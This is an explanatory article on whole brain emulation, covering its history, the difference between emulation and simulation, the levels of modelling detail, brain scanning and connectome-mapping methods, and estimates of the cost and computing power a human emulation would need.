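# Whole brain emulation as a route to human-like AI

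## What it means to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. A laboratory would scan one particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its cells and their connections, and run the model. The model should behave as the original brain would have, and for the same internal reasons. Popular writing usually calls this "uploading". Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Researchers have built models that cover all the neurons of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly. None of these models has all the parts that Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes as essential to an emulation, such as hormones and the rewiring that comes with learning.

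Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace the idea of brain emulation to 1929, when the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones without any break in consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the first popular account with technical detail in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. In Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, a robot surgeon writes a program that models the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and lets the patient switch back and forth between tissue and program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a technical report for Xerox, Ralph Merkle addressed the problem of tracing nerve cells through microscope images and forecast that a complete analysis of the human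 brain's wiring was only a few decades away. As of 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged in such detail measured about one cubic millimetre (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), assumed the technology existed and asked what would happen to wages and population once people could copy workers like software. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford after a two-day workshop there, supplied the definitions that the field still uses.

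### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. This signal is a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about a millisecond. The neuron's outer membrane contains ion channels, tiny protein pores that let electrically charged atoms through. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, these channels open in a chain reaction and the pulse runs down the axon. A spike is all or nothing, so a neuron's output varies in the rate and timing of its spikes. In recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from hospital patients, neurons often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

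A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another. In most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses also store information, which is why the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* treats transmission and storage together. They grow stronger or weaker with use, and new ones form while others disappear. The brain learns through these changes, which are called plasticity and can be visible. Merkle's report cites work on sea snails in which one identified synapse looked different in trained and untrained animals, and the difference correlated with the synapse's strength. A scan could not recover anyone's memories without physical traces of this kind.

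The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains, which supports only the claim that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for emulation, since an error of a quarter or so would not change the nature of the task.

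Synapse counts are much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or very roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. The most precise estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, yet it is already above the low end of that range. The brain also has about 84 billion cells that are not neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most are glia, which support and feed the neurons, and nobody yet knows how much of their activity an emulation would have to include.

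### Emulation and simulation

Programmers use "emulation" for software that makes one computer work like another, as when a laptop runs games made for an old console. The emulator reproduces what the console's processor and memory did with each instruction. It ignores the currents inside the old chips, because the games do not depend on them. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. In their terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of cause and effect, at some suitable level of description.

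They also give a stricter version in symbols. Suppose that a brain's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, which takes in the current input I, and that the brain's output O depends on its state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state X, a rule F and an output function G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes models that produce the right outputs only because someone chose G cleverly, while their internal workings are quite different from the brain's.

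If these conditions are taken literally, no brain model could meet even the weaker one for long. A circuit of only three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains produce meaningful states despite their noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would follow a course the original might equally well have taken. An emulation of a person therefore has to respond as that person plausibly would, but it need not predict what they will actually say.

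Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained only on one person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the prose and can produce convincing new entries in the writer's style, with the writer's opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory from the same causal trace that the brain used or report that it had no such memory.

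A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it, and so would a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a recording would take less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, each belonging to one particular pair of neurons out of some 10^22 possible pairs. The recording might well support a very good imitation of the person, however.

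A model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate measure, assessed against biological data once a model has the right kind of internal structure. They reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

### Scanning, interpreting and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three stages. In the scanning stage, technicians remove the brain, preserve it chemically, stain it, cut it into pieces, and image every piece finely enough to show the thinnest fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Mapping at this resolution destroys the tissue, so the person must already have died.

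Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, allows for lost data, follows each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types, and estimates the values the model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. The result is a database of the brain's parts. It includes the connectome, a wiring diagram that records which neurons connect to which others and through how many synapses.

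To run the model, a computer repeatedly updates this database using rules for how each neuron and synapse changes from one moment to the next, including changes from learning. The computer must also simulate enough of a body and its surroundings to give the brain something to sense and act on. Hanson expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad.

This procedure doesn't require a theory of how brains produce thought. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it was written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that emulation can work without such a theory, though they concede that researchers need some understanding of brain function to know which data matter and to test whether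 a model works. Zanichelli and colleagues also require recording activity in living brains, as a separate task from mapping structure, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how they behave.

### Eleven levels of detail

The definition of emulation leaves "some suitable level" unspecified, and the choice of level matters a great deal. John Fiala, a participant at the 2007 workshop, proposed a set of numbered levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. Higher numbers mean finer detail. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something.

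| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, with no neurons |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as working units, wired in the pattern common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
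| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
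| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A level 3 model represents the average activity of a neuron, or a group of neurons, over a short time rather than individual spikes. Each unit holds this average as a number and passes it to the units it connects to. Most artificial neural networks used in AI work roughly like this.

Level 4 adds the timing of single spikes. The typical model is a point neuron, which has no shape. It adds up its inputs, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. Each synapse has its own state, which changes with use.

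At level 5, modellers divide each neuron into compartments, short segments of dendrite or axon that each have their own voltage and mix of ion channels. Two inputs arriving on the same branch can therefore have a different effect from two inputs arriving far apart. Level 6 adds chemistry to each compartment, which lets the model represent slower influences on a cell, such as the build-up of a signalling molecule that changes how the cell responds to other signals.

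More detailed brain models require less understanding of how the brain works, but more computing power and data. A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builders must understand what each brain area does, which nobody fully does. A model of individual molecules rests on well-understood physics and would need impractical amounts of computing power and data.

Whole brain emulation depends on there being a level of detail below which a simpler rule can capture everything that affects the levels above. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation and accept that emulation is infeasible without it. Digital computers have this property, since their logic does not depend on the exact currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids lack it. Experiments must determine whether brains have it. Stimulating one neuron can be enough to influence an animal's decision about what it senses,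 which is a reason for caution about averaging over large groups of neurons, but the result doesn't show whether anything below the level of the cell matters individually.

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, even if most of a mature emulation could later run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one individual, and that a full account of what ion channels and the cell's internal chemistry contribute would probably take level 6 or finer. The thirteen participants Sandberg and Bostrom thank by name include Merkle and Hanson, who had been writing about the idea since 1989 and 1994, so the sample was not neutral and the poll deserves only modest weight.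 Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

A model can also represent details that nobody has measured. A level 5 model may include ion channels in every neuron even though its builders guessed most of the values. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, summarized in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, therefore proposes a scale for grading brain models by how much biological measurement constrains them. A simulation of 86 billion neurons with invented wiring would rank low on that scale, however detailed its level on the 2008 ladder.

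### Uploads, brain-like AI and AI designed from scratch

An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, with that person's memories and character. It is a demanding target, near the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success criteria, which has an inventory of parts at the bottom. A generic emulation, which would behave like a typical human but not copy any individual, would be easier.

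Brain-like AI, which some authors call neuromorphic AI, takes its architecture or learning methods from the brain without copying a particular brain. Its builders would loosely reverse-engineer parts of the brain, learning enough about how they work to make something similar. In a 1989 report, Merkle suggested that analysing natural brains might be faster than rediscovering the principles of intelligence unaided. Levels of detail in emulation run from abstract modules to molecules with no obvious break, so brain-like AI differs from a coarse emulation only by degree.

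AI designed from scratch may borrow a few ideas from the brain, but it does not copy the brain's organization. This is true of today's strongest AI systems, including large language models, whose architectures differ from the brain's. Asimov Press compares large language models to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and muscles.

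## How a brain is scanned and how long a human brain would take

To recover a brain's wiring, a scan has to show every synapse and the thinnest fibres. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres across, and the gap between the two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers therefore usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A voxel is a cube of tissue that the image records as one value. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 of them.

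### Why a living brain is out of reach

No instrument comes near this resolution inside a living brain. MRI covers a whole human head, but even a high-resolution scan of brain activity has voxels about a millimetre wide, and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 523 million synapses. Light microscopes can show single cells in a living mouse, but tissue scatters light, which limits them to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Even at the surface, an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, because light waves spread.

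Electrons and X-rays give sharper images, but neither suits living tissue. An electron microscope can image only a thin section or an exposed surface. X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, but finer images need higher doses of radiation, and the doses needed to resolve synapses can damage even dead samples.

Working on a dead brain also removes the time pressure. Once technicians have preserved the tissue, they can divide it among many machines and take years to image it.

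### Fixing, cutting and staining

The first step is fixation, in which technicians flush the brain's blood vessels at death with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They then take the brain out and cut it into slabs, because only small samples fit in the microscopes and chemicals soak slowly into thick tissue. Slabs about a millimetre thick have worked reliably. Bigger brains are harder to cut smoothly, and any tissue lost at a cut makes the fibres that crossed the cut harder to follow.

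For electron microscopy, technicians stain the slabs with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the membranes of every cell in the sample stand out. Other stains mark only selected neurons, so they can show where those neurons send their axons but cannot produce a full wiring diagram.

### Electron microscopy

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. In one method, a machine cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and the electron beam passes through each section in turn. In another, the microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, a blade or ion beam removes a thin layer, and the microscope scans the newly exposed surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives equally fine detail in all three dimensions. A blade removes 25 to 100 nanometres at a time and is faster over wide areas. Both destroy the tissue as they go, so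 laboratories that want to restain or re-image it collect sections on a silicon wafer or tape instead, and accept coarser detail in depth.

Scanning a surface with one beam is slow, so the fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones that scan neighbouring patches at once. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but changing samples and downtime reduce the sustained rate to between 100 and 200 million. An advanced instrument of this general kind costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintenance over three to five years costs about as much again. Only a handful of facilities worldwide own several.

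Electron microscopy shows the shape of brain tissue very well but reveals almost none of its chemistry. The images show where a synapse is and how large it is, but not directly which receptors it contains or which ion channels the cell has. Software can predict the neurotransmitter from the images, as Berg, Beckett and colleagues did for the fruit fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). Gap junctions, where two neurons pass current directly to each other, are about 2 nanometres wide and usually hard to identify. Anyone building a model from such a scan would have to infer these properties from other evidence.

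### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Technicians infuse a thin slice with a gel that swells in water, loosen the tissue's own structure so that it can stretch, and add water. The swelling gel pulls the molecules apart evenly in every direction. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart in the brain are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Routine protocols expand tissue 4 to 16 times, and newer ones reach 40.

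LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, uses this approach to produce full wiring diagrams. It expands mouse brain tissue about 16 times and stains all its proteins, which gives an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. The team traced the neurons with software built for electron microscope images and reached similar accuracy. Fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same sample, so researchers can also see gap junctions and distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. The team also trained a program to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed.

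LICONN's drawback is its speed. Using a standard microscope, the team took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, at about 17 million voxels a second. A faster system called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second and has imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours for each colour. Its parts cost only $175,000 to $250,000. However, its resolution is about 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth after a fourfold expansion, so it can be used to follow a few labelled axons through the brain but not to trace every axon. Its developers are working on a lens that, with more expansion, should reach 50 to 150 nanometres across, which is still coarser than LICONN's resolution.

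Expansion can stretch large samples unevenly, and antibodies have to reach their targets throughout the tissue. Researchers have imaged about 20 different proteins in one specimen, but each extra round of staining and imaging adds time.

### X-ray microscopy

X-rays penetrate deeply, so a laboratory needs far fewer cuts. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues used frozen samples in radiation-resistant resins to reach a resolution below 40 nanometres, and could see individual synapses. Their demonstration was specialised and covered only a small volume. Such work generally needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and laboratories already compete for time on these machines.

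The largest X-ray project, SYNAPSE, coordinates roughly ten synchrotrons and aims to image an entire human brain at 300-nanometre resolution. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that speed a human brain would take about 2.3 years. The scan will show cells and long-range fibres but not synapses. A scan with 10-nanometre voxels would need 27,000 times as many voxels, and SYNAPSE's roadmap includes no plan to go finer than 300 nanometres.

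### Aligning, tracing and proofreading

Software first lines up neighbouring images and corrects for stretching, folds and small movements. Some tissue is missing at the joins where technicians have cut it into blocks. Michał Januszewski of Google Research, quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, describes using a generative model to fill these gaps so that the tissue looks continuous. Filling the gaps makes later steps easier, but the filled-in tissue is an informed guess.

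Next, a neural network traces each cell. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it meets a membrane, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. Other networks find the synapses. The most important errors are splits, which break one neuron into pieces, and merges, which join separate neurons.

Even a very low error rate causes many mistakes, because axons are so long. A one-millimetre axon running through sections 20 nanometres thick appears in 50,000 images. If the software lost track of the axon once in every 10,000 images, the tracing would break about five times per millimetre, and some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. Wrongly merging two cells can be worse than a break, since it gives one cell all the connections of the other.

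People therefore check the results, a job called proofreading. For mammals, this has been the largest cost of the process. Tracing the part of one pyramidal neuron's axon near the cell body in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours of correction, or $400 at an outsourced wage of $10 an hour. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest cells to trace, so the average neuron should take less time. Fruit fly neurons are much easier to proofread. Berg and colleagues estimate 44 person-years of proofreading for 166,691 neurons, or about half an hour each at 2,000 working hours a year.

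PATHFINDER, a system that Google researchers and others described in 2025, reduces the proofreading that people have to do. It first generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, which processes a larger region, then identifies which of the resulting shapes are plausible for a neuron. On high-quality electron microscope images of mouse brain, the system raised proofreading throughput 84-fold. Missing sections and other image defects cause many of the errors that people have to fix, so laboratories with poorer images should expect a smaller gain.

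### Barcodes

Protein barcoding addresses the same problem by giving neurons labels that software can read anywhere along their fibres. Researchers inject viruses carrying genes for a set of marker proteins. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and makes those proteins throughout its body and branches. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, the software can look for the same combination of proteins on the other side.

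E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit developing the method, explains that 18 markers, each either present or absent, give 2^18 = 262,144 possible combinations, or barcodes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so about 270 would share each barcode even if the barcodes were spread evenly. Neurons can share a barcode as long as the software wouldn't otherwise confuse them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, about 10 million of the 80 billion neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and that position could help tell some of those apart.

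In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, expanded fivefold, E11 Bio's system made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than tracing with a single colour. It could match pieces of the same neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres (a micrometre is 1,000 nanometres), which methods that rely on shape alone could not be expected to do.

The main obstacle is delivering the genes. A promising virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the cells it does reach make the markers unevenly, so the far end of an axon may carry a slightly different code from the cell body. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so a person whose brain was to be scanned this way would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death, which is much more to ask of someone than donating their brain afterwards.

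Some researchers avoid imaging. In Connectome-seq, neurons make RNA barcodes, and proteins carry them to the synapses. The researchers then isolate the synapses and sequence the RNA. Two barcodes in the same synapse show that their neurons are connected. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes the method's use on more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse circuit. It is much cheaper and faster than microscopy. But it doesn't record the cells' shapes, so an emulation would still need those from another source.

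### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, of a worm, took more than a decade to map. Gerry Rubin, who arrived at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1971, recalls in International Business Times that the group bought a large computer to trace the worm's neurons, found after about two years that it was far too weak, and switched to photographic prints and coloured markers. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connectome in 1986, combining images from several worms.

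The table shows the main maps since then. The figures for the worm, zebrafish, mouse and human come from Zanichelli and colleagues. Those for the female fly come from Neuroscience News' *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created*, and those for the male fly come from Berg and colleagues.

| Tissue | Size | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 neurons | First map in 1986; about ten datasets by 2025 |
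| Fruit fly, female brain | 140,000 neurons | Completed in 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 neurons | Preprint in 2025, published in 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | Under 0.1 mm³ | Imaged several times; proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons | Traced by software; about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human, temporal cortex | 1 mm³, about 16,000 neurons | Traced by software; 104 neurons proofread in the first release |

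In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, gave the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of asking for "the impossible" (Princeton University, 2025). Researchers have now mapped that volume in the mouse sample, which contains four kilometres of axons, according to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. The sample is only about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is less than 0.0001% of a human brain.

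No larger brain map seems to have appeared in 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), which announced publication of the male fly connectome in September, calls it the largest to date. The mouse sample is about twelve times bigger by volume, so the claim makes sense only for finished maps. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at this resolution, but two American projects are each working towards 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. According to Live Science, the fly researchers plan to map larval zebrafish and a tiny adult fish called Danionella next.

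Even a finished connectome has gaps. In the male fly, 98.9% of the neurons' detected nuclei belong to a proofread neuron, but only 40.1% of the synaptic connections have both ends attached to proofread neurons. Most of the rest involve small fragments on the receiving side that nobody has joined to a cell. The software that detected the synapses also missed about a fifth of them, and nearly a fifth of those it reported were false. A map like this is excellent for finding out which kinds of neuron connect to which, but it would be a poor basis for copying one individual's memories if those depend on the strengths of particular synapses.

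### How many microscope-years a brain takes

A simple formula gives the imaging time:

microscope-years = volume / (voxel volume × voxels per second × seconds per year)

A microscope-year is the output of one microscope running continuously for a year. If voxels are 10 nanometres wide, each has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 of them. At a sustained 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would take 2.5 billion seconds to scan the brain, or about 80 microscope-years of work. Twenty microscopes would take four years. No one has attempted such a scan.

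A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres is 2,400 times larger and contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. Scanning it would take about 190,000 years on one of the same microscopes, or ten years on 19,000 of them running day and night.

The scanning time depends heavily on voxel size, because halving a voxel's width multiplies the number of voxels by eight. A human brain would take about 24,000 microscope-years with 20-nanometre voxels, but these are at the coarse end of what researchers accept and would make thin axons harder to trace. The scanning speed is also uncertain. At 100 million voxels a second, the lower end of the sustained range, the estimate for 10-nanometre voxels doubles to 380,000 microscope-years.

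Actual projects suggest that 200 million voxels a second is optimistic. Berg and colleagues used seven ion-beam microscopes for 13 months to collect 160 trillion voxels of fly tissue. Each machine averaged about 670,000 voxels a second, some 300 times slower than the formula's rate, though these were a slower type of microscope chosen for very fine detail in depth. For multi-beam machines, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate elsewhere in their report that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, while the formula gives 16. If the higher estimate is right, a human brain would need about half a million microscope-years.

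Expansion microscopy is currently slower. At LICONN's speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But the microscopes are cheap and ordinary, and the slow step is the optics, which engineers can change. Combining LICONN's sample preparation and voxel size with ExA-SPIM's speed would reduce the total to about 16,500 microscope-years. At ExA-SPIM's current prices, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and tracing. No such combination exists yet, and every extra round of staining would lengthen the scan.

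### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, scanning a mouse brain at 10 nanometres produces about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of data. A human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (thousands of exabytes), depending on its size. One estimate put the digital storage available worldwide in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes, so the raw images of a single human brain would fill about a seventh of it.

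Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives a much lower figure of 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes for a mouse connectome. This probably refers only to the hippocampus, the region Google's project is mapping, for which Zanichelli and colleagues quote 25,000 terabytes.

Compression makes the amount of data manageable. One recent method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming later tracing, which would reduce the data for a human brain to roughly 20 exabytes. A one-year scan would then produce about 5 terabits a second, and Google has demonstrated data centre networks that carry 13,000 terabits a second. But compression discards detail, and researchers do not yet know which features matter for an emulation. Early projects will probably want to keep more of the raw data, because a destructive scan leaves only the images to work from.

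### What it would cost

Tracing has become much cheaper since the 1980s. In 2025 dollars, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of preparing, imaging and checking one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish, whose neurons are smaller and simpler than a mammal's. They warn against drawing a precise trend line from published results, because projects differ in image quality, computing power and what they count as a traced neuron. This record is less dependable than the long record of falling computing prices.

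In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for a whole mouse connectome. Asimov Press reports that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, while proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. With 70 million neurons in the brain, proofreading would cost $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the same group of authors with a lower proofreading figure, "upwards of $1 billion", but also with the statement that proofreading makes up more than 95% of total costs, which fits only the higher range.

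Asimov Press now estimates that a mouse connectome would cost about $100 million and take roughly five years. It attributes the lower cost to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. The proofreading part of this estimate is plausible. Asimov Press says PATHFINDER allows 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue to be proofread per hour. If this means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. That is around a hundredth of Wellcome's lower figure, but it would still use most of the $100 million, so barcodes would have to reduce proofreading further to leave enough for imaging and other work.

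The larger doubt is whether the three methods will work together at that scale. LICONN's sample was about 500,000 times smaller than a mouse brain, and the barcoding sample was about 50,000 times smaller. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain was achieved on electron microscope images, not on images of expanded tissue. The $100 million figure is best read as a target that these advances have made reasonable, and the Wellcome figure as an estimate of what the job would have cost with 2023 tools.

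If each electron microscope lasted five years, the 190,000 microscope-years needed to scan a human brain would still require 38,000 machines. At current prices, they would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion to buy, and about the same again to maintain. Proofreading at PATHFINDER's rate would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion at the same wage. BetaNews reported that Viren Jain of Google Research told an interviewer in 2024 that mapping a whole human brain with the methods of the time might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years. A 500-year scan would need about 380 multi-beam microscopes running at their best sustained speed.

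## The computing power a running brain needs, and why scanning trails it

To run an emulation, a computer has to update every neuron and synapse many times for each second of brain activity. The speed this takes is the product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = entities × operations per update × updates per second

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain emulation range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), because nobody knows how detailed a faithful model must be. A coarse model might track synapses, while a finer one might track short stretches of dendrite.

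### What the 2008 roadmap calculated

At level 5 of their ladder, which covers voltages and ion channels, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations to update each one, and 10,000 updates a second. Steps of a ten-thousandth of a second are short enough to trace a millisecond spike. The total is:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s

The table gives their figures for the neighbouring levels as well.

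| Level | Entities | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, average activity | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4, spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^18 chemical concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1,000,000 |

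The level 4 numbers multiply to 10^19, so the printed total is ten times too low. The level 5 total may be ten times too high, because the roadmap's table describes the 1,000 operations as those needed to simulate a compartment for one millisecond, and a second has 1,000 milliseconds, not 10,000. Even with both corrections, level 5 needs a hundred times as much computing power as level 4. Simulating the body and surroundings adds very little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses needs several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what a level 4 brain needs.

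### Why later estimates are lower

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to run a model with less detail inside each neuron. The model has five compartments per neuron, enough to separate the cell body from the main dendrites, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. In the data accompanying their report, each neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s and each synapse takes 80,000. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98% of which is for the synapses.

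This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's level 5 figure, although the two estimates use similar amounts of computation per compartment. Dividing 3.45 million FLOP/s among five compartments gives each one 690 operations per millisecond, compared with the roadmap's 1,000. (This similarity is another reason to think that the roadmap's total should have been 10^21.) The estimates differ in how many compartments a brain needs. The roadmap's 10^15 is equivalent to 10,000 per neuron, or about one per synapse, while five per neuron gives only 4.3 × 10^11.

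No experiment has settled which number is closer to what an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could require hundreds of compartments per neuron. Their estimate also leaves out long-term plasticity, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories. It excludes the computing power needed to fit the model to biological data before running it, which they found too variable to estimate.

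In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a much lower figure, about 10^15 FLOP/s, but he was estimating the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does them. A program that did so could use any method, and in the terms of the 2008 roadmap it would be at most a simulation.

Part of the gap between 10^15 and 10^19 comes from different ways of counting operations. If neurons fire about once a second, the brain's synapses carry 170 trillion signals a second, and a few operations per signal gives roughly 10^15. Zanichelli and colleagues instead count eight operations per synapse at every step, 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. The rest of the gap comes from biology that a task-based estimate can ignore. Moravec compared the retina with image-processing programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got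 10^14 instructions a second. Estimates like these are useful for guessing how much computing a machine needs to be as capable as a person, but of little use for guessing how much it needs to copy a person's brain.

### Why memory limits more than arithmetic

Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, can do about 10^15 operations a second, but only on the dense grids of numbers that make up a language model. A brain's wiring is sparse, with each neuron connected to only a few thousand of the 86 billion others, so the chip must use its general-purpose circuits, which do 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second. At that rate, reaching 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 chips.

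Moving the data would take far more chips than doing the arithmetic. Each synapse's state takes up about 16 bytes, so reading 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means fetching 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read only about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so the job would need about nine million chips, whose arithmetic circuits would spend most of their time waiting for data.

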